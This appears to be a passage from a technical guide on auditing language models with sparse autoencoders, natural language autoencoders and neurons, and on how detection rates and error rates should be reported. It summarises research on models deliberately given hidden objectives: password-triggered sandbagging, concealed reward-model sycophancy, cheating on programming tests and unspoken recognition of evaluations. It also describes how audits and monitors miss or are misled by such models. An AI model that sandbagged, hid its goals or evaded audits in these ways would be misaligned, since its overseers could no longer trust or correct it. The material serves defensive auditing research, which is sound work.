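| Label predicts no activity | 100 | 899,100 | 899,200 |

When the label predicts activity, it is right 900 times out of 100,800, or 0.9% of the time. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, gives the general formula:

precision = π × Se / (π × Se + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp))

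Here π is the share of cases that are active, Se is the share of active cases the label gets right, and Sp is the share of inactive cases it gets right. To be right half the time when it predicts activity, this label could be wrong on only about one inactive token in 1,100.

The result also depends on the unit of text. A latent that is active on 0.1% of tokens is active in at most 3.2% of 32-token passages. With the same 90% accuracy on passages, at most 23% of the label's predictions of activity would be correct. A score therefore means little unless the people reporting it state the unit and how common activity was in the test.

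Some metrics barely change when a label is too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues started with labels that fitted, then ran two tests. In one they randomly doubled the number of cases each label applied to, and in the other they removed half the cases. A good metric should fall in both tests, but only five of the 18 metrics did. These included correlation and F1, which combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of activity that the label predicts. For a latent that is active on 0.1% of tokens, doubling the number of tokens a perfect label applies to lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, but lowers balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, only from 100% to 99.95%.

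Even correlation failed on the commonly used mixture of strongest and random examples, because it contains too few of the ordinary inactive cases that would show that a label is too broad.

### Scoring without a written label

A low score can mean that the latent is hard to interpret or that the labelling model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose separate these two causes with an intruder test that uses no label. A person or a language model sees five passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick out the one that does not.

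The researchers did the test themselves on 105 latents from a small model and found the intruder 64% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. With the most strongly activating passages, they reached 78%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated closely with theirs (0.83). Detection scores for written labels correlated much less (0.48), although fuzzing scores did better (0.77). A detection score alone therefore gives an auditor a fairly poor guide to whether people would find the latent's examples coherent. Chanin's repeated runs showed that the scores are also noisy.

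The intruder test doesn't measure how often a latent fails to activate on its concept, because all the test's positive examples come from passages where the latent was active. A latent that misses half the occurrences of a concept could still get a perfect score.

### False alarms and misses

A latent labelled "deception" can be active when nobody is deceiving anyone, for example in a recipe with the word "mock" in its title. An auditor can often catch this error by reading the passage. The latent can also be inactive during real deception, and then nothing prompts the auditor to look. These misses matter most to an auditor who reports finding nothing, but label scores rarely reveal them. If a concept is rare, the test passages where the latent is inactive will almost never contain it.

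Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, directly measured how often latents miss text they should activate on. They gave a language model passages that activated a latent, without any label, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the latent. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had label scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

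To check whether the new passages were just poor imitations, people compared some of them with the original examples without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate their latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it. Most of the failures therefore came from the latents rather than from poor imitations.

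Eighty-two of 1,347 is only 6%, but the test excluded latents that were active fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and latents that needed more than a short stretch of context. These filters removed 79% of the latents in dictionaries this wide. They would probably have removed a latent for strategic deception, which is rare and depends on context.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased passages and checked whether the same latents stayed active. In TopK SAEs on GPT-2, raising the number of latents allowed to be active from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction, but the share of rare latents (those active in 0.5 to 5% of cases) that stayed active after paraphrasing fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Common latents mostly stayed active. Even the rare latents were at least five times as common as the latent in the base-rate example.

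Many of the lost latents were close to the cutoff, where a small change in activation lets another latent take their place. Rewriting removed 94% of the latents nearest the cutoff and 0.6% of those farthest above it. Some of these losses may be correct, since a latent that tracks a particular phrase should stop firing when the phrase is gone.

Tian and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with dictionaries that allowed more active latents missing less on average. The two teams used different texts and mostly different types of SAE, and Huang and colleagues looked separately at rarer latents, so both results could be right. But an auditor can't work out a latent's miss rate from the dictionary's settings and has to measure it. Recording the latent's score before the cutoff is applied also helps, because a score just below the cutoff is much weaker evidence of absence than one far below.

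### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Three faults in how SAEs divide up concepts produce misses or mixed meanings.

In *feature splitting*, several latents share one concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". This does little harm if the auditor finds both latents, but an auditor who monitors only one will miss the cases the other detects.

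*Feature absorption*, as in the earlier example of lies about a test result, is harder to notice because the general latent still seems to work. Chanin and colleagues studied it through spelling, where the right answer is known. In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 is active on most words that start with S, but on "short" a latent for that word, 1085, is active instead. Latent 1085's direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's, but its activation on "short" is about five times as strong, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

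The researchers then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched latents off one at a time. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This word-specific latent was therefore supplying the first-letter information that the general latent appeared to track.

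They found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) compared types of SAE on the same spelling task, using dictionaries of 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. The absorption rate is roughly the share of words for which the first-letter latents fail and a more specific latent represents the letter instead. It was 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs and 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs, whose training penalizes such gaps.

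Matryoshka SAEs therefore seem the better choice for an auditor who needs general concepts, though they explained slightly less variance (70% compared with 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka latents also miss more cases as the dictionary gets wider. An absorption rate measured on first letters doesn't show how often absorption affects a concept like deception.

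In *feature hedging*, an SAE with fewer latents than there are features merges parts of features that tend to occur together (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025, *Feature Hedging*). Suppose apologies have the direction (1, 0), half of them come with a refusal in the direction (0, 1), and the SAE has only one latent, which always has a strength of 1. The average squared error is 0.5 if the latent's direction is (1, 0), but only 0.25 if it is (1, 0.5). Because training minimizes this error, the "apology" latent ends up including half of the refusal direction, and amplifying it would also push the model towards refusing.

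Hedging gets worse in narrower dictionaries and absorption in wider ones, so changing the width can't remove both.

### Interpretability scores and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, used 90 SAEs on three models to test whether amplifying a latent with a clear meaning reliably makes the model express that meaning. They gave each SAE an average label score and a steering score. A language model rated whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and the steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Text that repeated "cake" over and over would therefore get zero, however well it expressed the concept.

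The two scores were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.30. In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with the better label score also steers better about 65% of the time. The researchers then measured how much amplifying each latent changed the model's confidence in its next word, and used this to keep only the latents that steered best. The correlation fell to 0.08, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

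These comparisons show that a dictionary's good average label score is poor evidence about a latent's causal role, so an auditor has to test that role separately. The comparisons are between whole dictionaries, so they don't rule out that clearly labelled latents steer better than other latents in the same dictionary.

### Switching off, amplifying and replacing

Causal tests change a latent and observe the model's output.

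| Test | What the auditor does | What a clear effect supports | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off | Removes the latent's contribution, or sets it to its average | The latent contributed to this output | That the label is right |
| Amplifying | Adds a multiple of the latent's direction | The direction can produce the behaviour | That it did so in the original case |
| Replacing | Copies in the latent's strength from a matched conversation | The latent carries part of the difference between the conversations | Which other latents also carry it |

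Any large enough change to a model's activations changes its output, so the auditor needs a comparison. The simplest is to repeat the test with random vectors of the same size. Random latents from the same dictionary are probably a stricter control, because they point in directions along which the model's activations vary. A latent that is no different from the random ones would still have a larger effect than all 100 of them about 1% of the time, so an auditor who tests 100 candidates against 100 random latents should expect about one to pass by chance.

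The auditor also has to check for side effects. If switching off a "deception" latent makes a model stop lying, the latent may have represented deception, or the change may have left the model unable to write a coherent reply. To help tell these apart, the auditor can measure fluency, factual accuracy and unrelated behaviour before and after the change, and do the same for the random controls.

### How far switching off resembles a gene knockout

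Switching off a latent resembles a gene knockout in removing one thing and leaving the rest of the system in place. To avoid disturbing anything else, Chanin and colleagues kept the *remainder*, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and subtracted only the latent's own contribution:

x′ = x − f_i d_i

Here f_i is the latent's strength and d_i is its direction. In the first SAE example, the activation was (3, 2) and the two latents had directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), each with a strength of 2. Switching off the second latent leaves an activation of (1.8, 0.4). The activation's component along that latent's direction falls from 3.4 to 1.4, which is 41% of its original value. Of the 1.4, 1.2 comes from the other latent, which points partly the same way, and 0.2 comes from the remainder.

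A model may go on behaving deceptively even after the auditor switches off a latent that represents deception, because later layers can use the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. That part can be large. The SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues compared left 28 to 30% of the variance unexplained.

The auditor could instead remove the whole component along the direction. In the example, this leaves (0.96, −0.72) and also reduces the component along the other latent's direction from 3 to 0.96. Removing one concept more thoroughly does more damage to others that overlap with it.

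A gene knockout stops the cell from making the protein anywhere, but a language model can hold copies of the same information at several tokens and layers. Chanin and colleagues couldn't measure feature absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because attention had already copied a word's first letter to a later token. Switching off latents at the original word then had little effect, even though the model was still using the letter.

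A clear effect relative to random controls is fairly good evidence that a latent contributed to a behaviour, but finding no effect is weak evidence that it didn't.

### Choosing latents by their causal effect

Switching off every latent in a large dictionary one by one would take too much computation. OpenAI researchers earlier compared a model before and after harmful training and tested the latents whose activity had changed most. But a latent's activity can change a lot without causing the harmful behaviour, and the method requires two versions of the model. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead estimates each latent's effect from a single model.

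They have the model answer the same prompt several times and choose one reply with the bad behaviour and one without it. For each latent, they ask how much less likely the bad reply would become if the activation's component along the latent's direction took its average value. They estimate this with

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activation, ā is the average activation, d is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the reply's loss changes with the activation. Suppose the component is 3 above average and the loss falls by 0.02 for each unit of it. Then δ = 0.02 × 3 = 0.06, so setting the component to its average should raise the loss by about 0.06. The researchers subtract the same estimate for the good reply and average the differences over many prompts. They need only one gradient per reply to cover all the latents, about two million in their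 usual dictionary.

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate, which can fail for large changes. It also leaves out the SAE's encoder, so it can be high for a latent that the encoder would leave inactive. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore tested the top 100 latents by steering and compared the effects with the typical range for random latents.

One model had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and another sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. In both models, more of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the behaviour than of those chosen by change in activity.

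The same latent came first in both cases and had the strongest steering effect on both behaviours. GPT-5 described the latent's strongest examples as long political arguments, but amplifying it made the model write aggressive and provocative text, often with violent rhetoric. An auditor searching labels for "misaligned" or "harmful" would probably have missed a latent labelled "political argumentation".

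### What "the deception feature was inactive" would need

The claim assumes that one latent stands for deception and that the auditor would have seen it if it had been active. Each assumption needs support:

| Evidence | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The exact dictionary, latent, threshold and tokens examined | Several latents could be "the deception feature" |
| The miss rate on conversations with known deception of the relevant kind | The latent is often inactive when the concept is present |
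| The false-alarm rate on similar honest conversations | The latent responds to arguments, fiction or words like "honestly" |
| The latent's scores before the cutoff | The latent was only just inactive |
| Readings from more specific latents and from a second dictionary | Splitting, absorption and accidents of one training run |
| A probe on the raw activations | The dictionary doesn't contain the concept |
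| A causal test on known deception, with random controls | The latent tracks talk about deception, not the model's own deception |

The miss rate takes the most work to measure. If the latent is active in all of 59 independent deceptive conversations, the auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such cases. Lowering that bound to 1% at the same confidence requires 299 conversations without a miss. *Test models* can supply some of these conversations, though a latent that detects planted deception may miss other kinds.

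The auditor also has to report misses and false alarms at the same threshold, since lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. A suitable measure for a latent would be the share of positive cases it detects when it raises false alarms on 1% of negative cases, which *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports for probes on an honesty benchmark.

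Low error rates on ordinary text may not hold if somebody is trying to mislead the auditor. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) showed that small, deliberate changes to an input can alter an SAE's readings while barely changing the model's own activations.

With this evidence, an auditor could write: "Latent 4,021 stayed below its threshold in all 500 test conversations. It exceeded that threshold in 184 of 200 conversations where the model was known to be lying about its actions, and in 2 of 200 similar honest ones." The measured miss rate is 8%, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13%. The claim covers only lies about the model's actions in conversations like the tested ones, not other forms of deception.

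## Trial audits on models with planted behaviour

The checks so far each test one step of the process, but an audit depends on all of them. A *trial audit* tests the steps together. Researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it, some with the tool and some without. The difference in success rates shows how much the tool helps in practice, which depends on the dictionary, the labels and how well people use the tool.

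A good trial also includes clean models. Without them, an investigator who accuses every model of something would look very good.

### A model trained to please its graders

In 2025, Anthropic researchers published an early trial of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second model that scores replies. The researchers wanted a test model that secretly did whatever it believed the reward model would score highly.

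Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who reused the test model, report that its first stage of training included made-up documents about a nonexistent Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal the reason. Investigators had to find the motive behind the odd behaviour.

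*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the planted behaviour. This is encouraging, but with only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%. People also can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so later studies have mostly used AI agents as investigators.

Agents that audited this model with an SAE succeeded if the SAE's training text included the documents about the Oxford study, and failed if it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful SAE worked partly as a search engine for incriminating text. The dependence on training text matters for shared dictionaries, because their makers rarely have the private data a developer used for further training.

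### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger trial with 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown the behaviour.

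Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used only examples of replies that did not admit the behaviour. A stronger method, KTO, also penalized the original admissions. The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways and combined each way with both concealment methods, which produced 56 models.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the test model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right. Each tool had 16 runs per model, or 896 in all.

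| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the test model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% with a helper model writing the inputs |
| User sampling: the test model writes the user's messages | 53.2% with a helper |
| Prefilling: the agent supplies the first words of the reply | 51.6% with a helper |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
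| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behaviour tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the model's internals. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model, and no tool that used activations helped. Another tool made the model write users' messages, and the model wrote messages in which users said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool and a helper, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with weaker concealment.

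Sheshadri and colleagues used Goodfire's public SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, so the trial tested a shared artifact on altered copies of the model it was made for. A language model filtered out tokens whose latents had no common theme, and the agent was then shown the strongest latents from 50 general prompts. This gave the agent little benefit on any of the four types of model.

The SAE did help with one model, which was biased against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight with the SAE. But it found the bias in 15 runs by prefilling with a helper, and the model was one of 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools.

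In another case, the SAE found latents about the format of competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on programming tests. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. The dictionary and its labels had already provided a relevant lead, so a better dictionary might not have helped.

Tools can also make an agent worse at finding some behaviours. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found a model's excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 without them, but it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. It relied on the transcripts and explored less. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A stronger agent might handle such distractions better.

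How the researchers planted and concealed a behaviour affected success as much as the choice of tool did. Average success was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with KTO. On the KTO models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

AuditBench has no clean models, so it can't measure false alarms. It also counts an audit as successful if any of ten guesses is correct, which makes success easier than in a real audit, where somebody has to decide which suspicion to act on.

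### Clean models that look guilty

The UK AI Security Institute included clean models in a trial about *sandbagging*, in which a model hides how capable it is (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to decide which were sandbagging. The blue team could compare each model with a small model it knew to be honest.

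Two of the five models were sandbagging. Cedar, based on Llama 3.3 70B, imitated a much weaker model unless its instructions began with a password. Oak did badly only on hacking puzzles, and only when its tool description had the usual four-space indentation.

The other three were clean, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages mid-reasoning. The third, Yew, was the blue team's trusted reference model with added layers that did nothing.

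After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified one of the five correctly. It would have got three right by calling every model clean. It put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95%, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". (The scoring rules rewarded confident answers, so its stated confidence was probably exaggerated.)

Reading transcripts had worked in an easier practice game, but here it misled the team because Cedar made the same kinds of mistakes as a weaker model and the clean models' habits looked suspicious. Changing the instructions to bring out hidden ability also misled the team, because some clean models improved more than Cedar did.

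Simple probes for deception did better. Their scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tasks, but they also responded to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. In one very useful check, the team told each model to underperform and looked at whether the probe's score rose. On Oak the score didn't rise, so the team rightly ignored that probe.

The blue team then had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question brought out Cedar's hidden ability, and the team identified it. The team also cleared one of the clean models but withdrew its correct verdict on Oak, so it finished with two right out of five. It ran out of time to try the same training on the hacking puzzles, where Oak's score later rose by about 35 percentage points.

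This was the best method in the trial, although it is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it. One clean model also improved by 10 points on difficult science questions.

Taylor and colleagues tried SAEs only after the answers were known. They found some suspicious latents but couldn't say whether a blind team would have avoided false alarms. They also say that one blue team and ten models, including those in the practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

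### How natural language autoencoders learn to describe activations

The two halves of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) are copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* has to rebuild the activation from that description.

Both copies need initial training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a model would be "thinking about" at that point. They trained the verbalizer to turn the activation into Claude's answer, and the reconstructor to turn the answer back into the activation. After this step, an NLA typically explains 30 to 40% of the variance. When the researchers skipped the step in early experiments, some runs produced garbled text.

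Reinforcement learning then improves the descriptions. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes a description, the reconstructor turns it into an estimate ĥ, and the basic reward is

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

In the released NLAs, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to estimate the activation more accurately from the descriptions. A penalty also helps keep the text readable.

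Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8), and two descriptions lead to estimates of (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). Their squared errors are 0.08 and 0.80, so training favours the first description. Training would still favour it if it contained an invented quotation, as long as its estimate remained closer to h.

NLAs sometimes invent details. Given a passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, one named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Its claims about themes were right more often than those about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The false claims were usually still related to the text.

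Explained variance is a poor measure of this problem, because it rose during training while the rate of false claims stayed about the same and the writing got worse. To check whether the two copies had developed a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

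An auditor can check a claim about the input against the input itself, but has no direct way to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had to look for indirect evidence.

### Results of audits with NLAs

The researchers gave NLAs to an agent auditing the test model with the fake Oxford study. In this trial, agents without access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts. SAEs trained on the same general text did not reliably help.

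Searching the training text was the simplest method, and it worked well when it was available. Agents that could search only the first-stage training text often looked for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. NLAs added nothing in that condition.

The NLA result also has caveats. The verbalizer began as a copy of the test model, which had been trained on the Oxford documents, so some of what it wrote may have come from that training instead of the activation. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, but one for a layer two thirds of the way through did not. An auditor with a new model would not know where to look, as the researchers did from earlier work.

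In one test from the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, the model used a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 when the answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and deception appeared in the text only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict but had not planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph also supported the suggestion that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, because latents for "ends with 91" were active before the tool had returned anything.

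The explanation for the replies in Russian had support besides the faulty training data. When the researchers changed "vodka" in the prompt to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

To measure how often the model recognized a test without saying so, the researchers took 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description for any of those tokens mentioned an evaluation. This method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, as expected if the flags track what the model believes.

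The 5% threshold is hard to justify, though. It comes from ordinary coding conversations, where the method flagged two of 50, both about designing evaluations. That result is compatible with a true rate from 0.5% to 14%. The method also checks 50 tokens per response, so if one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned an evaluation, it would flag about 5% of responses by mistake. Evaluations with rates much higher than 5% are therefore better evidence than those just above it, which show very little.

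On a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, NLAs flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model openly mentioned being tested. The sample of 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant words, and even the descriptions at neighbouring tokens didn't reflect them. A low rate of flagged responses is therefore poor evidence that a model didn't recognize a test.

### Using a released NLA

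Neuronpedia (2026) has announced contributions from other people in addition to the NLAs that Anthropic released. Anthropic's staff could make an NLA for the model they were studying, choose its layer and search the training data to confirm a suspicion. Someone using a released NLA has to accept the maker's choice of layer and usually can't search the training data.

Training a new one takes a lot of compute but is feasible. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Using one is slow because it generates about 500 tokens of text per activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation would take five million tokens.

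If the audited model is a fine-tuned version of the one the NLA was made for, the auditor also has to check that the NLA still works. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between versions but did not study it carefully. An auditor could start with these checks:

| Check | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Explained variance on the audit's own conversations | The NLA doesn't fit this model or kind of text |
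| The scale at which the activation enters the verbalizer | A set-up error, since the output is sensitive to this |
| False claims about passages the auditor can read | A high rate of invention |
| The same reading on matched conversations without the suspected content | A habit of the verbalizer, such as mentioning tests everywhere |
| Several descriptions of each activation, including neighbouring tokens | A claim that appeared only by chance |

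Even an NLA that passes all of these tests provides only leads. The auditor should confirm any important claim by changing the prompt, using a different tool or finding evidence in the training data, because another description from the same NLA may repeat the same mistake.

### Reading the model's own neurons

Auditors who read a model's neurons directly don't have to validate a dictionary. This approach works only if the neurons are interpretable, and several 2026 studies suggest that many are.

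Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE latents do. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures come from preliminary audits and depend on the cutoff below which the researcher ignores an activation.

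Neurons may also be less sparse in other models. In the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested, keeping the 320 strongest of 4,096 neurons in each layer, about 8%, raised the loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. An auditor would therefore have to read a great many neurons to give a complete account of a large model, although looking for one suspicious neuron may still be practical.

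Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found behaviours such as backdoors, which appear only after a trigger, by comparing the neurons of fine-tuned test models with those of the original models. This comparison requires the original model, which an outside auditor of a closed model won't have.

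Automated labels can still leave out what a neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Since November, Neuronpedia has covered 8.6 million neurons in nine models, which means many auditors will depend on descriptions they haven't tested.

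| What needs checking | Shared SAE | Shared NLA | Model's own neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the audited model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Differences between training runs of the tool | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accuracy of the words | Labels | Descriptions | Labels, especially after further training |
| How often an audit misses what it is looking for | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Using neurons makes the first two checks unnecessary, which saves a lot of work. But neurons don't cover everything, because information that attention moves between tokens may not show up in any neuron until an MLP responds to it. A trial audit is still the way to find out how often an investigator using neurons misses a hidden behaviour.

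### What a detection rate can support

Suppose investigators find the hidden behaviour in 18 of 20 trials. The estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% range is roughly 68 to 99%. To see what this means for a real audit, suppose that 10% of models hide something and that 5% of clean models cause a false alarm. If the detection rate is d, the chance that a model hides something despite a clean result is

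0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9 × 0.95)

| Detection rate | Hidden behaviour despite a clean result | Hidden behaviour after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 68% | 3.6% | 60% |
| 40% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 15% | 9.0% | 25% |

A report of a clean audit should therefore include the detection rate and its range, because readers can't otherwise tell which of these cases applies.

Measuring the false-alarm rate requires separate trials on clean models. If an investigator flags none of 20 clean models, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 14%. Suppose 10% of audited models have a hidden behaviour and the investigator detects 90% of those. An alarm would then mean a 67% chance of a hidden behaviour if the false-alarm rate were 5%, but only 42% if it were 14%. As with a latent's miss rate, lowering the limit to 5% requires testing 59 clean models without an error.

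A high success rate also doesn't show that the tool was responsible. If investigators succeed in 18 of 20 trials with the tool and 12 of 20 without it, a difference at least that large would occur about 6% of the time even if the tool had no effect. Trials this small can detect only large improvements.

Repeating trials on the same model adds less information than testing new behaviours. If the 896 runs behind AuditBench's 58.0% figure were independent, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. But they cover only 14 behaviours, and some are much easier to find than others. At the extreme, if an agent always found a given behaviour or never did, the runs would provide only as much information as 14 observations. Finding eight of 14 would give a range of 29 to 82% for the success rate. Testing ten more behaviours would help predict success on a new behaviour more than thousands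 more runs on the same 14.

### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

The main objection to trial audits is that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. Researchers usually train the behaviour in quickly, using data about little else. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, and that simple tools can sometimes recover what the training data was about. A behaviour that developed slowly over months of varied training might not leave such a clear trace.

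AuditBench supports part of this objection. The same behaviours were much easier to find when the models had learned them from documents, so a detection rate depends partly on how the test model was trained. If every model in the trial had learned from documents, the results would have greatly overstated how well several tools work.

Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than accidental ones. A red team can train a model to mislead investigators, as it did with Cedar, while nobody is trying to hide an accidental fault. Taylor and colleagues point out that direct training also removes one source of evidence. A model that decides for itself to sandbag may reason about it in writing, whereas theirs had only learned to perform badly. But a model with its own reasons for sandbagging might adapt when someone tries to catch it.

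There is little evidence from natural faults. NLAs helped to explain Russian replies that nobody had planted, but the researchers had already noticed the replies. Finding the cause of a known fault is easier than discovering one that nobody suspects, so this case is weak evidence of how often an audit would detect hidden faults.

Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models made in many different ways, since nobody knows which kind most resembles a future dangerous model. That seems right, and auditors should give more weight to results on the hardest group of models than to the average. They can also adjust for natural behaviours being harder to find than planted ones. If natural behaviours were only half as easy to find, a 90% detection rate would fall to 45%, and the risk left after a clean audit in the earlier example would rise from 1.2% to 6.0%.

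Developers could improve the evidence by keeping early versions of models that turned out to have serious faults and giving them to investigators who don't know what went wrong. These faults would have arisen in ordinary training, though the collection would still leave out any that nobody has noticed.

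## Recording origin, versions and faults

A detection rate from a trial audit applies to the exact tool the investigators used. If somebody later converts the dictionary to another format, replaces its labels or uploads a corrected version under the same name, the published rate may no longer hold. So an auditor needs to know whether a downloaded file is the one its maker released, how the maker produced it, and what faults others have since found in it. Good software exists for checking files, but records of how makers trained their dictionaries are patchy, and nobody seems to keep a shared list of faults.

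### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic *hash* is a short number that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, always produces a hash of 64 characters, whether the file is a small table of labels or a 50-gigabyte model. Changing one weight in the file changes the hash, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who reports a dictionary's hash lets any reader check whether they have the same file.

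A hash doesn't identify who made the file. Someone who breaks into a maker's account and replaces a dictionary can also replace the hash printed beside it. A digital *signature* guards against this with two linked keys. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard for signing AI models from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It works as follows:

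1. The publisher's program calculates a hash for every file in the release and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The program signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file.
3. The user downloads the release and the signature, and gets the public key from a source they trust.
4. The user's program recalculates the hashes and compares them with the signed manifest. If any listed file has changed, the check fails.

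One signature for the whole release suits dictionaries well, because an auditor with the correct weights can still draw wrong conclusions if someone has swapped the configuration file or the label table. But labels on Neuronpedia aren't part of the maker's release, so the maker's signature doesn't cover them.

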